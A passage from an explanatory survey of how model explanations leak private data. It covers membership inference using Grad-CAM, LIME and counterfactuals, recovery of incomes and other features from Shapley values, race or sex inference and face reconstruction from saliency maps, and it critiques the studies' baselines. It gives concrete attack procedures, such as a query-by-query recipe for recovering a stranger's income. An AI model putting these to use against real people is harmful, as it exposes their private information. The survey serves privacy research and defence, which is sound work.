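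The result is the opposite on CINIC-10, where the version without explanations does no better than the older attack, and adding explanations raises the number of members found from 50 to about 200. On CIFAR-10, the version without explanations improves on the older attack, and adding explanations improves it by a similar amount again. On the small traffic-sign dataset, 0.6 per cent is only nine records, so the differences are hard to interpret. The results vary so much between datasets, for unclear reasons, that a single figure for what explanations add to this attack would be misleading.

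The comparison is also flawed because the version without explanations alters whole segments, while the guided version alters pixels. But Liu and colleagues ran another check on CIFAR-100, replacing the Grad-CAM ranking with a random one. That version found 3.4 per cent of members, compared with 5.0 per cent for the full attack, which also suggests that most of the gain comes from the procedure.

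In a further experiment, the attacker took the explanations from the shadow model instead of the target. On CIFAR-100, this attack found between 2.2 and 3.7 per cent of members, with an AUC between 0.915 and 0.931. Oksuz and colleagues quote these figures as representative of the attack, although its main results are higher. The attack found more members, 3.9 per cent, with no explanation at all, so explanations from the wrong model seem to be worse than none.

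Withholding explanations won't necessarily stop the attack, because the attacker already needs the target's confidence on many altered images and can use the same access to run LIME or Kernel SHAP. For those two methods, an explanation from the operator mainly saves the attacker queries. An explanation adds more leakage if the operator limits queries tightly, or if the explanation would be hard to estimate from outside.

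Liu and colleagues also added their measurements to stronger attacks that use predictions. One tracks the loss across a series of copies that imitate the target at different stages of training. On CIFAR-100, this attack found 5.8 per cent of members by itself and about 16 per cent with the new measurements.

The benefit was smaller for an attacker with more shadow models. On CIFAR-10, the likelihood-ratio test of Carlini and colleagues improved from 1.1 to 2.6 per cent with 16 shadow models, and from 7.2 to 8.3 per cent with 256. Neither experiment has a version without explanations, so the repeated alterations may account for much of these gains too.

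The attack can still work when the shadow data comes from a different source. For a target trained on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues trained the shadow model on ImageNet images of the same classes, and the share of members found fell only from 1.2 to 1.0 per cent. Using a shadow model with a very different architecture weakened the attack more.

### Aiming at the easiest records

Liu and colleagues' attack requires confidence scores, but in 2024 Ma and colleagues published an attack that tests how firm a prediction is when a service returns only a label. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attacker uses feature importance to choose which altered versions of an image to submit, with a limit of 500 queries. The attacker then estimates the missing confidence from the share of these versions that keep the original label. Hamdache and colleagues instead report that the attacker uses the explanation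 to choose which features to remove until the label changes.

Ma and colleagues select "forgettable" records, which they expect to be especially vulnerable, and make claims only about those. This gives high precision but low coverage. If an attack considered 5 per cent of the members and found 40 per cent of them, it would find only 2 per cent of all members. The attack could still seriously harm the people it identified, but the 40 per cent would be a poor measure of the risk to a typical person. Oksuz and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how they selected the records and whether a real attacker could have done the same.

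### Reading the distance from a LIME explanation

Hamdache and colleagues' attack doesn't alter the record at all. The linear model that LIME fits near the record has a boundary of its own, and the attacker calculates how far away it is:

$$d(x) = \frac{|e\cdot x + b - 0.5|}{\lVert e\rVert}$$

Here $x$ is the record in LIME's scaled units, $e$ is the list of LIME coefficients and $b$ is the intercept, the local model's constant term. The sum $e\cdot x+b$ is the local model's estimate of the probability of the predicted class, and the attack treats 0.5 as the boundary. The length of the coefficient vector, $\lVert e\rVert$, is how fast the estimate changes when the record moves in the steepest direction.

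If the local model gives 0.9 and $\lVert e\rVert$ is 0.5, the probability has to fall by 0.4 to reach the threshold of 0.5. It falls at a rate of 0.5 per unit, so the record's distance is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If the estimate were the same but the coefficients were four times as large, the distance would be 0.2.

The attacker then sets a threshold using records whose membership is already known. Hamdache and colleagues test both possible rules, that members are farther from the boundary or that they are closer, and keep the one that classifies the known records more accurately. They then choose the threshold at which the rule is about equally accurate for members and non-members.

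On the Purchase dataset, two known records produced a threshold of 10.76 and a rule that treated smaller distances as a sign of membership. This rule wrongly flagged most non-members as members. With about 30 known records, the threshold fell to 5.72 and the choice of whether smaller or larger distances indicated membership became stable. Testing each new target then takes one query.

Hamdache and colleagues tested the attack on small neural networks trained on four datasets. One of these, Location, records places that people visited. The table gives the attack's average accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members, and includes three counterfactual methods for comparison.

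| Dataset | Gap attack | LIME distance | Counterfactual distance, three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 69% | 85% | 85–95% |
| Location | 66% | 71% | 74–80% |
| Texas | 65% | 64% | 63–82% |
| Adult | not reported | near 50% | 49–51% |

The gap attack is a useful baseline because it needs only the predicted label and the true one. The attack using LIME outperforms it by 16 percentage points on Purchase and 5 on Location, but is slightly worse on Texas. It always has the advantage of not requiring the target record's true label, so the acquaintance could use it without knowing whether the applicant repaid an earlier loan.

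The gap attack's accuracy also shows how badly these models overfit. On equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is 50 per cent plus half the difference between training and test accuracy. Its 69 per cent accuracy on the Purchase model therefore means that the model was about 38 percentage points more accurate on training data than on test data. The difference was 25 points in Shokri and colleagues' main experiment and almost zero for the Adult model, whose members and non-members were at nearly the same distances.

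Hamdache and colleagues report average accuracy and AUC, but no true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. Their rule is about equally accurate for members and non-members, so at 85 per cent accuracy it wrongly flags about 15 per cent of non-members. If an attacker tested 10,000 people of whom 100 were members, the rule would flag 85 members and 1,485 non-members. Only about one in 18 of the people flagged would be a member. A stricter threshold might identify some members reliably, but the published results don't show whether it would.

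### Why LIME leaks here when it did not before

Shokri and colleagues found no membership signal in LIME explanations. Their test used only the variance of the coefficients, which provides the same kind of information as $\lVert e\rVert$. The new attack also uses the intercept and the record itself, so it can compute the local model's estimate of the target's confidence. A LIME explanation therefore lets an attacker approximate that confidence even when the service returns only labels.

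This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it directly. Hamdache and colleagues cited the earlier failure but did not run the variance test on their own models. Some of the difference could also come from the models, since Shokri and colleagues tested LIME only on networks trained on very small samples.

If the attack succeeds because it approximates confidence, it should add much less when the service already reports confidence. The coefficients might still help, because two records with the same confidence can be at different distances from the boundary. Measuring this would require an attack on the same models' confidence scores, which the comparison doesn't include. The service would also have to report the intercept or the local model's estimate, because the distance can't be calculated from the coefficients alone.

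The formula fits these datasets only roughly. Purchase has 100 classes, so the model can predict a class with a probability of 0.2 if every other class has less. The formula gives estimates of 0.2 and 0.8 the same numerator, although the model is far more confident in the second case. LIME's local model can also differ from the real one, especially where the real boundary curves sharply. The attack succeeds on Purchase despite these errors, and a better estimate of distance might improve it.

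### Is it realistic to know 30 members?

The attack does not need shadow models, but it does need records whose membership is already known. Hamdache and colleagues suggest that these could come from a partial leak of the training data or from the attacker's own contribution to training a shared model. For example, a hospital in a joint project could set the threshold with its own patients' records, then test patients from elsewhere.

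The acquaintance has a harder task because past borrowers, even if 15 could be found, would not know whether the lender had used their records for training. Non-members are easier to find, since any record created after training will do if it resembles the training data. If newer applicants differ from older ones, the threshold may separate new records from old ones instead of non-members from members.

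The LIME threshold settled at a calibration set size of 30 on Purchase and Location, and Hamdache and colleagues list 30 calibration requests in their comparison with other attacks. However, their description of the data split assigns 270 to 300 members and the same number of non-members to calibration, so the figure of 30 is uncertain. The evidence that a small set is enough is better for counterfactuals. One counterfactual attack on Purchase averaged 92.8 per cent over 30 random draws of 30 members and 30 non-members, as good as with the full calibration set.

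Liu and colleagues tried a similar shortcut, in which the attacker plants records in the target's training set and uses them in place of a shadow model's members. The attack worked better when planted records made up a larger share of the training set, but an attacker who can plant many records already has unusual influence over the model.

An attacker can also infer membership with one query per target without an explanation. *OSLO* (Peng, Roh and colleagues, 2024) alters a record just enough that its label should change only if it is a non-member, then asks the target model for a single label. To find the right alteration, the attacker first trains several imitation models on additional data, 25,000 images in the CIFAR experiments. With LIME, the attacker can use a much smaller set of records instead of training these models, but must know which of the records are members.

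LIME also saves an attacker work, because the operator's server runs the thousands of model evaluations behind each explanation. An attacker who sees only labels has to make such queries one by one. With about 10,000 labels per record, Choquette-Choo and colleagues' attack reached 87 per cent on Purchase, 89 on Location and 80 on Texas, all higher than the LIME attack, though on different target models. Labels alone can therefore reveal a great deal to an attacker who can make enough queries. LIME helps an attacker most where the operator limits queries, because a limit that blocks 10,000 requests for labels may still allow 31 requests for explanations.

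### Distance to a counterfactual

A counterfactual shows the distance to the boundary more directly, because it is a record on the other side. The applicant's counterfactual has an income of 42 thousand, so the acquaintance learns from one reply that the distance is 12 thousand. In 2023, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel used this distance to test for membership.

Oksuz and colleagues' results varied greatly. On a dataset of home-equity credit applications, one counterfactual method let the attack find 5.1 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, about five times the rate of guessing. Several configurations on Adult and a diabetes dataset stayed close to chance. Ezzeddine and colleagues later experimented on recordings of brain activity and found that adding counterfactual information raised an attack's accuracy from 58 to 77 per cent.

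Hamdache and colleagues' most successful method was Growing Spheres, which samples points in widening shells around the record until one gets a different label. It reached 95 per cent on Purchase and 82 per cent on Texas. The search sometimes hit its limit before finding a counterfactual, more often for members. On Texas, it found one for 96 per cent of non-members but only 78 per cent of members, so a failure to find one is also a clue to membership.

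Members can also be closer to their counterfactuals than non-members are. Hamdache and colleagues tested image classifiers with a method called DiVE, which uses a generative model to produce a counterfactual, a changed image with a different label. On CIFAR-10, an attack that treated images with closer counterfactuals as members was right 84 per cent of the time. The opposite rule would have been wrong about most of the images.

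## Can a person's private data be computed back from their Shapley values?

A thief who steals an applicant's rejection letter has her Shapley values but not the figures behind them, and he wants to know her income. She is at risk even if the lender never trained its model on her record, because the explainer computed those values from the figures on her own application.

### The linear case

If a lender's model is linear and the explainer treats the features as independent, each Shapley value is $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, the feature's weight times its difference from the background average. The thief knows neither the weight nor the average, but he can find both with two invented applications. He enters incomes of 30 and 50 thousand and receives income scores of −0.2 and +0.2. The score rose by 0.4 over 20 thousand, so the weight is 0.02 per thousand. It would be zero halfway between the two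 incomes, so the average is 40 thousand. If a stranger's letter gives a score of 0.5 for income, the stranger earns

$$x_i = 40 + \frac{0.5}{0.02} = 65 \text{ thousand}$$

The two invented applications can differ in every feature at once, so two queries are enough no matter how many features the model uses. The same method works on the toy lending model, which has a weight of 0.5 and an average income of 40 thousand. The applicant's Shapley value of −5 correctly gives an income of 30 thousand.

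The calculation works only if the scores explain the model's linear output. A logistic model is linear in the log-odds, but if the service explains the probability instead, the score for income also depends on the missed payments. The letter and the thief's queries must also come from the same version of the model, with the same background data.

Rounding also limits how precisely the income can be recovered. If the letter gives one decimal place, 0.5 could stand for anything from 0.45 to 0.55, so the income lies between 62.5 and 67.5 thousand. If the weight were ten times smaller, the same rounding would leave a range 50 thousand wide.

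Toma's *AIモデルの説明可能性 Shapley値からの属性推定リスクの評価とその対策*, a Japanese paper on inferring features from Shapley values, proves a version of this result. The target model is a linear regression, and the attacker fits a second linear regression that predicts features from exact Shapley values. The reconstruction has no error once the attacker has more records than there are features. The attacker needs more than two records because the regression does not assume that each score depends on a single feature. A feature with a weight of zero cannot be recovered, because its score is zero for everyone.

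Oksuz and colleagues report that a 2024 paper by Toma and Kikuchi, *Combinations of AI Models and XAI Metrics Vulnerable to Record Reconstruction Risk*, shows the same exact recovery. They caution that commercial services generally return approximate Shapley values, so the proof does not describe an attack on those services.

### Learning the way back from similar records

Few models in use are this simple. *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (Luo, Jiang and Xiao, 2022) introduces two attacks that work without a formula for the model.

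One attack requires records from the same population as the victim, which a rival bank would already have. The attacker submits these records to the explaining service and collects their Shapley values, then trains a small neural network to predict each record from its scores. Given the scores from the victim's report, the network predicts the victim's record. Because the network takes all the scores as input together, it can account for interactions between features. It can also use patterns in the population, such as the link between age and income.

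Several records can have the same Shapley values, in which case no method can tell them apart using those values alone. If a model checks only whether income is above 40 thousand, everyone above that line may get the same Shapley value for income. Luo and colleagues motivated the attack with a theorem, but withdrew the theorem in a revised version because its proof contained an error. They now rely on the observation that no two records in their experiments had identical lists of Shapley values.

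### Matching one score at a time

The other attack needs no records of real people. It assumes that the model is roughly a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, so that each score depends on one feature:

$$\phi_i(x) \approx f_i(x_i) - f_i(x^0_i) + \varepsilon$$

Here $x^0$ is a single reference record, which Luo and colleagues use in place of background averages, and $\varepsilon$ is the error from approximating the Shapley value. The attacker proceeds as follows:

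1. Send random applications to the service, drawing each feature independently, and collect the scores.
2. Take one score from the victim's report and find the random applications whose scores for that feature are closest to it.
3. Keep at least 30 of them, along with any others whose score differs from the victim's by less than a fifth of the range that the Shapley values cover.
4. If the feature values in the kept applications spread over more than 40 per cent of the feature's range, give up on that feature.
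5. Otherwise, use their average as the estimate.

For example, suppose the thief sends 100 applications to the linear lender, with incomes spread evenly between 0 and 100 thousand. The income scores run from −0.8 to 1.2, so a fifth of the range is 0.4. The stranger's score is 0.5, so he keeps the applications with scores within 0.4 of that, from 0.1 to 0.9. Their incomes run from about 45 to 85 thousand, and the average is close to the stranger's true income of 65 thousand.

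The estimate is worse near the ends of the range. For someone earning 95 thousand, the 30 closest applications have incomes of about 70 to 100 thousand, so the estimate is 85 thousand. Two queries and some algebra would give a more accurate estimate for this lender, but the matching attack also works on a curved function if similar scores come from similar feature values.

Luo and colleagues describe this attacker as having no background knowledge, but every feature in their experiments ranged from 0 to 1. To recover an income in thousands, an attacker needs at least a rough idea of the lowest and highest incomes the lender sees.

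### Sampling error and important features

Approximate Shapley values vary at random with the orderings that the explainer happens to sample. Luo and colleagues estimate how much information about a feature survives this noise. If the scores and the noise both follow normal distributions, the number of bits is

$$I(x_i;\phi_i) = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma_{\phi}^2}{\sigma_{\varepsilon}^2}$$

where $\sigma_{\phi}^2$ is the variance of the feature's scores and $\sigma_{\varepsilon}^2$ is the variance of the noise. If the scores vary no more than the noise does, they reveal nothing, but they also explain nothing. If their variance is four times that of the noise, they reveal one bit, roughly enough to tell whether an income is above or below the middle.

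The formula also shows why an attacker recovers important features most accurately. The linear lender's income scores span 2 points, so noise of 0.05 shifts an estimate by only 2.5 thousand. If the scores for a minor feature span only 0.02, the same noise hides them completely. The formula leaves out interactions. In many models, a feature's score also depends on the person's other features, which acts as noise for an attacker who looks at one score at a time.

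Luo and colleagues used artificial data to test how a feature's importance affects the learned attack's error. Of the 12 features, three determined the outcome and nine were random. They scaled all features to run from 0 to 1. The attack's average error was between 0.04 and 0.06 for the three informative features and between 0.12 and 0.13 for the others.

Real data fitted the pattern less neatly. Among the features reported for a credit card dataset, the one most strongly correlated with the model's output had an error of 0.06, and one with almost no correlation had an error of 0.28. On hospital records of diabetic patients, the most strongly correlated feature had an error of 0.124, barely lower than the 0.126 for a feature with almost no correlation. These errors aren't adjusted for how easy each feature is to guess, which may blur the pattern.

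Sampling error offered little protection. Luo and colleagues tested the matching attack on gradient-boosted trees, using both exact Shapley values and approximations from only 37 random orderings. The attack returned estimates for 48 per cent of the credit card values with the exact Shapley values and 47 per cent with the approximations. For the diabetes values, the figures were 51 and 47 per cent.

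### Tests on Google, Microsoft and IBM tools

Luo and colleagues used six real datasets, covering income, bank marketing, credit cards, diabetes, truck failures and insurance. They trained models on 60 per cent of each dataset, gave the attacker another 20 per cent to use as similar records, and attacked the remaining 20 per cent, so none of the victims were in the training data.

The researchers deployed their own models on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure and queried them as a customer would. For IBM, they ran its explanation package on their own computer. The tests show that an attacker could use the scores from these companies' explainers, but they did not involve real customers' reports.

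With 100 queries, the learned attack was off by about 10 per cent of a feature's range on average, which would be six years for ages ranging from 20 to 80. The matching attack was off by about 14 per cent on average, counting only the features it estimated.

The table shows how often the matching attack gave an estimate on Google's platform, with 100 queries and with 1,600. Luo and colleagues call this the success rate, although it includes estimates that are far from the true values.

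| Dataset | Neural network | Support-vector machine | Random forest | Gradient-boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card, 23 features | 59% → 80% | 56% → 96% | 45% → 59% | 47% → 75% |
| Diabetes, 24 features | 39% → 83% | 38% → 70% | 28% → 45% | 32% → 54% |
| Truck failures, 170 features | 78% → 99.7% | 90% → 96% | 31% → 49% | 29% → 38% |
| Insurance, 85 features | 95% → 97% | 61% → 75% | 32% → 45% | 30% → 34% |

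Extra queries often let the attack estimate more features, but they improved accuracy only slightly. On the credit card neural network, going from 100 to 1,600 queries reduced the average error by 0.03 for the learned attack and 0.05 for the matching attack. A limit on queries would have to be very strict to prevent either attack.

Random forests and gradient-boosted trees, each made of 100 decision trees, were harder to attack than the neural networks and support-vector machines. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the tree models' more complicated decision boundaries. A tree's output also changes in steps, so people whose incomes fall on the same step can get the same score.

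The Microsoft and IBM tools used SHAP's regression method instead of sampling orderings. The matching attack usually estimated fewer values on these tools than on Google's, but with 1,000 queries it still estimated at least 30 per cent of them.

The attack's errors should be compared with those of guesses made without the Shapley values. On the Adult income dataset, with a neural network on Google Cloud, the learned attack had an average error of 0.077, compared with 0.193 for drawing a random value from each feature's real distribution.

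A random draw is a weak baseline, however. Always guessing a feature's average does at least as well in expectation, and guessing a fixed value can at best halve the random draw's error, to 0.097 here. The attack's error is lower than that, so the Shapley values do reveal something about the individual.

For the matching attack, Luo and colleagues used an even weaker baseline, random numbers drawn without using the real distribution. They did not try to reconstruct the records from the prediction alone, so we don't know exactly how much more the Shapley values leak. But one prediction can hardly determine 14 features, so most of the improvement over guessing probably comes from the Shapley values.

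### A weak attack can make an explanation look safe

Luo and colleagues also ran the learned attack on LIME scores for the Adult model. Its error was 0.188, almost as high as for a random draw, and they concluded that their attacks are specific to Shapley values. But a network that ignored the scores and always returned the averages would probably have done better, so the high error may reflect how the attack network trained more than what LIME reveals.

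Toma reached the opposite conclusion after running the learned attack with the same four types of model on Adult, bank marketing and credit card data. Toma counted a feature as recovered only if the attack found the right category or came within a set distance of the right number. The table shows the average results.

| Explanation | Features recovered with 100 auxiliary records | Features recovered with 1,600 auxiliary records |
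|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 65% | 77% |
| LIME | 62% | 83% |

The attack beat random guessing in every case except LIME on the Adult dataset with gradient-boosted trees and only 100 auxiliary records, where its error was higher than for guessing. The attack therefore seems to need more auxiliary data against LIME, but LIME is not safe from it.

The number of features recovered also depended on the attacker's optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training. Toma tested four optimisers and recovered the fewest features with plain stochastic gradient descent and the most with RMSprop, which adapts the step size as training goes on. Adam, another adaptive method, also did well.

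A small example in the same paper shows how much an attack's success can depend on the model the attacker uses. Toma explained a linear regression with four features, then tried two models for recovering the feature values from the explanation. Another linear regression recovered every value exactly, but a decision tree had an average error of 1.00 on features that mostly ranged between about −1 and 2. Someone who had tried only the decision tree could have wrongly concluded that the explanation kept the data private.

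### Later work

Few studies have followed up on this work. Oksuz and colleagues, who searched the literature up to August 2026, list only two that reconstruct records from Shapley values, by Luo and colleagues and by Toma and Kikuchi (2024). Other recent papers study different leaks. For example, *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization* (2025) examines forecasts of household energy use. Its attack classifies a household as likely to be in the training data if a few appliances, such as the kettle, dominate the household's SHAP scores.

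*差分プライバシーを保証したモデル説明DPGD-Explainに対するレコード再構築リスクの実験評価* (Toma and Kikuchi, 2024) tests the learned attack on explanations with added noise. The explainer, DPGD-Explain, fits a local linear model much as LIME does. Its noise limits the influence of any one record in the reference data and isn't meant to hide the record being explained. On the Adult dataset, the attack recovered fewer features when noise was added, but still more than guessing did.

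In Toma and Kikuchi's test on film reviews, each record showed which of 500 common words a review contained. Surprisingly, the attack's success rate was higher with noise than without. They suggest that the attack network had failed to learn from the noisy scores and often predicted that a word was absent, which is usually right because any one review lacks most of the 500 words.

They checked by measuring how well the attack ranked words that were in a review above words that were not. In their example, the AUC was 0.72 without noise and 0.57 with it, where 0.5 is chance. So the noise had reduced the leak, although the success rate suggested the reverse. The success rate can be misleading in this way for any dataset in which most people share the same value for a feature.

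### When is the threat real?

The attack is useful only to someone who has another person's explanation report but not that person's record. A customer who asks for an explanation of their own application learns nothing new about themselves, and a loan officer can already see the applicant's file.

A report may be stolen, posted online or deliberately shared without the record it explains. Luo and colleagues point out that a company might send explanations to an outside firm that checks its model for bias or errors. Companies and customers may treat the scores as harmless and take less care with them than with the original data.

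Many reports print the feature values beside the scores, so an attacker does not need to compute them. Luo and colleagues found both values and scores in the demonstrations of IBM's toolkit and the SHAP library, but only scores in Google's. *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy* (Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common SHAP chart that plots each training record's feature value against its score, so anyone who sees the chart can read off the values. Removing the values from a report is a sensible first step, but it is not enough if the exact scores remain.

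The attacker also needs to query the same explainer. This is easy if a lender explains its decisions to anyone who applies, and much harder if only staff can use the system. Training the model with a privacy-preserving method would not help the applicant, because it protects only the people in the training data.

An attacker who knows the victim may need less than these experiments assume. The acquaintance could enter what they already know about the applicant, then vary the income until the service returns the score in her letter. Interactions are no longer a problem because the other features stay fixed, and if the score rises steadily with income, each query can halve the range of possible incomes. Ten queries would narrow a range of 100,000 to about 100, provided the scores are precise enough.

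## Can explanations reveal a sensitive attribute or rebuild an image?

The attacks on Shapley values try to recover every value in a record. An attacker may need only one fact about a loan applicant, such as her race, which the lender may never have asked for. If the model classifies photographs instead of loan applications, the attacker may want to reconstruct the image.

### Learning race or sex from the scores

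*Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations* (Duddu and Boutet, 2022) presented the first attack of this kind on feature importance explanations. It works like Luo and colleagues' learned attack on Shapley values, except that the neural network predicts only race or sex. The network outputs a probability, and the attacker picks the cut-off that works best on his own records, for which he must already know the attribute.

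Duddu and Boutet tested two settings. In one, the sensitive attribute is among the model's inputs, and the attacker sees the explanations but not the records they explain. In the other, the operator has removed the attribute from the training data and the inputs.

When the sensitive attribute is an input to the model, its score can reveal its value. Suppose the lender's model adds 3 points for men, and 60 per cent of past borrowers were men. With the average borrower as the baseline, every man gets a score of 3 × (1 − 0.6) = +1.2 for sex and every woman gets 3 × (0 − 0.6) = −1.8, so an attacker can tell a borrower's sex from the sign alone.

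Removing the attribute deletes that score, but correlated features can still reveal the attribute. Suppose the lender stops using sex and instead takes off 3 points for part-time work. Among 100 women and 100 men, 40 women and 10 men work part-time, so the average deduction is 0.75 points. Measured against that average, a part-time worker scores −2.25 for this feature and everyone else scores +0.75. Of the 50 people with −2.25, 40 are women, so an attacker who sees that score can guess "woman" and be right 80 per cent of the time. The other score is a weaker clue, since 60 per cent of the people who have it are men, but a network can combine many such clues.

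### What the attack found, and the baseline it lacked

The four datasets cover census incomes, criminal defendants in Florida (COMPAS), law students and credit card customers. Duddu and Boutet used one neural network design throughout (Oksuz and colleagues list four families of target model for this study). They explained its predictions with Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, DeepLift and GradientSHAP. DeepLift compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input, and GradientSHAP uses gradients to approximate Shapley values. The attacks targeted only people who were not in the training data.

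Duddu and Boutet measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of people labelled "white" who are white, with recall $R$, the share of white people whom the attack labels "white":

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The average F1 was 0.92 for race and 0.88 for sex when the attribute was among the inputs, and 0.83 and 0.77 when it was removed. Duddu and Boutet did not compare these scores with the F1 from giving everyone the same answer, which can also be high. If a share $p$ of the people are white, always answering "white" gives a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, and so an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$.

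The shares appear in *Dikaios* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022), an earlier paper on attacks that use only predictions. In the census data, for example, 90 per cent of people are white and 68 per cent are male. The table compares the constant answer with both attacks. The ranges cover the four explanation methods, and Duddu and Boutet took the prediction figures from the earlier paper.

| Dataset and attribute | Constant answer | Attribute is an input: predictions | Attribute is an input: explanations | Attribute removed: predictions | Attribute removed: explanations |
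|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, race | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.90 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Census, sex | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.80 | 0.82–0.85 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.64 | 0.63–0.65 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.88 | 0.86–0.89 |
| Law, race | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Law, sex | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.56–0.99 | 0.72 | 0.54–0.70 |
| Credit, age | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79–0.81 |
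| Credit, sex | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72–0.74 |

Duddu and Boutet label the credit attribute "race", but according to *Dikaios* it is age.

When the sensitive attribute is a model input, explanations can reveal it, sometimes almost completely. On COMPAS, always guessing the same race scores 0.66. An attacker using the model's predictions barely improves on that, while one using the explanations scores 0.95 or more. The importance score for race alone was enough for an F1 of 0.95 to 0.99. On the credit data, the explanations did not help the attacker.

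When the attribute has been removed, the attack on explanations has a higher F1 than a constant answer in only one row, sex in the census data. But F1 is a poor guide here because the attacker chose the cut-off to maximise it, which favours labelling nearly everyone the same way when one group is a large majority. Accuracy is a better measure. The reported precision and recall imply that the attack was right about 74 to 78 per cent of people for sex in the census data, against 68 per cent for always answering "male". For race on COMPAS, they imply 57 to 60 per cent, against 51 per cent for always answering "non-white". The attack on predictions did no better than a constant answer in either case.

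The explanations revealed something about a removed attribute in two of the eight cases. In the other six, the precision was within about two percentage points of the group's share of the population, so the attacker's labels were about as precise as random guesses. Duddu and Boutet's conclusion that removing the attribute fails to protect it is too strong for these results.

The comparison with predictions is also imperfect because *Dikaios* describes attacks on records from the target models' training data, while Duddu and Boutet attacked new records.

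### Did the scores reveal more than the other features would?

A thief who has only the letter learns something about the applicant from the score for part-time work. An acquaintance who already knows her working hours can guess her sex from them without the score, just as an attacker can guess ethnicity from a postcode.

The distinction matters because, in the setting with the attribute removed, Duddu and Boutet's attacker can choose the inputs, so they already have the record. A fixed model computes the explanation from that record, so the explanation can't contain more information about the person's race than the record does. The right comparison is a network trained to predict race directly from the other features, which Duddu and Boutet did not run. Oksuz and colleagues ask that future studies include this baseline and report the share of each group.

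Duddu and Boutet answer the objection by pointing out that race and sex have an average correlation close to zero with the other features, and they conclude that the attack exploits private information the model has memorised. But an average near zero can include strong correlations. If a file has one column for "husband", one for "wife" and fifty unrelated to sex, the average correlation is near zero, but the first two columns still reveal the sex of every married person. Correlation also measures only straight-line relationships. On COMPAS, the Integrated Gradients score for race had almost no correlation with race by their measure, yet the attack recovered race from the scores for sensitive attributes with an F1 of 0.99. And a model can't have memorised the race of people who were not in its training data.

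Some of the low results come from weak attacks. When law students' sex was among the model's inputs, attacks inferred it with an F1 of 0.56 from the full list of Integrated Gradients scores, but 1.00 from the scores for the sensitive attributes alone. The full list includes those scores, so the attack that used it must have missed usable information.

The same caution applies to the finding that adding predictions to the explanations did not help the attack. The F1 hardly changed in most cases, but for sex in the census data it fell from between 0.82 and 0.85 to between 0.63 and 0.70. Duddu and Boutet suggest that the predictions make the groups harder to tell apart. But a well-trained attack could ignore the predictions, so the fall probably reflects a training problem.

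Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025), in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the attack with the attribute among the inputs. They replaced the law student data with hospital patient data and tested Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, SHAP and LIME. The attack came closest to random guessing on the credit data, which agrees with the earlier result. It recovered less from SmoothGrad than from Integrated Gradients, and less from LIME than from SHAP. Adding noise to the scores usually weakened the attack. They also ruled out correlated features as the cause because the average correlations are low, but the attack doesn't need correlations here, since the attribute has its own score.

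### Why a saliency map helps to rebuild a picture

Suppose a school uses a model to read pupils' emotions from photographs of their faces. The thief steals the model's output for one pupil, which consists of a saliency map and six numbers, one for each emotion. He wants to know who the pupil is.

Six confidence scores for emotions reveal little about what a face looks like, because thousands of people can look equally surprised. The explanation map adds a number for each pixel or region, on the same grid as the photograph. If the model relies on the eyes and mouth, the map shows roughly where they are and how far apart.

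One common method puts the picture into the map more directly, by multiplying the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's brightness. If two neighbouring pixels both have a gradient of 0.2 and the map shows 0.18 and 0.02, their brightnesses are 0.9 and 0.1. The attacker doesn't see the gradients, but a network can learn what they usually look like in photographs of faces.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, built such a network. The attacker sends his own photographs to the target model, collects the predictions and maps, and trains the network to turn each reply back into the photograph. Training minimises the squared error:

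$$L = \sum_{x}\big\lVert R\big(f(x),\phi(x)\big) - x \big\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is one of the attacker's photographs, $f(x)$ is the prediction, $\phi(x)$ is the map and $R$ is the reconstruction network. $R$ starts with a 4 by 4 grid and repeatedly doubles the grid's width and height, adding detail each time, until it has a full image.

Zhao and colleagues tried several ways of feeding in the map, and the results improved as the network kept more of the map's layout:

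- The simplest version lists the map's values in one long row beside the prediction, so the network has to work out for itself which values were neighbours.
- Another version uses convolutional layers, which look for patterns among neighbouring cells, and compresses the map to 64 numbers.
- A U-Net adds shortcuts that carry the map's grid, at several levels of detail, to the matching stage of the reconstruction. An eye in the upper left of the map can then guide the upper left of the picture.
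- The best version combines the U-Net with the plain list of values.

Reconstruction quality also depended on the type of map. Gradient multiplied by input gave the best reconstructions, followed by Grad-CAM, the plain gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output back through the layers and divides it among the pixels. All four gave better reconstructions than the prediction alone. Grad-CAM beat the plain gradient even though its grid had only 16 by 16 cells, probably because it is built from feature maps, which are filtered versions of the photograph.

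### Why maps for several classes reveal more

Grad-CAM can produce a map for any class, so a service might explain both why the pupil looks surprised and why she does not look angry. Each map is a different weighted sum of the same feature maps, with negative totals set to zero.

Suppose two feature maps have values of 3 and 1 in the same grid cell. An explanation map for "surprised" that adds them shows 4, which could also come from 2 and 2. An explanation map for "angry" that subtracts the second from the first shows 2, and only 3 and 1 fit both results. Explanation maps for other classes can also fill in areas that one map has set to zero.

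Reconstructions were better with maps for all classes than with a map for only one, and better still with the separate feature maps, of which the emotion model has 512. Developers may want the feature maps for finding faults, but ordinary users would lose little if these were withheld.

### How often could the attacker identify the person?

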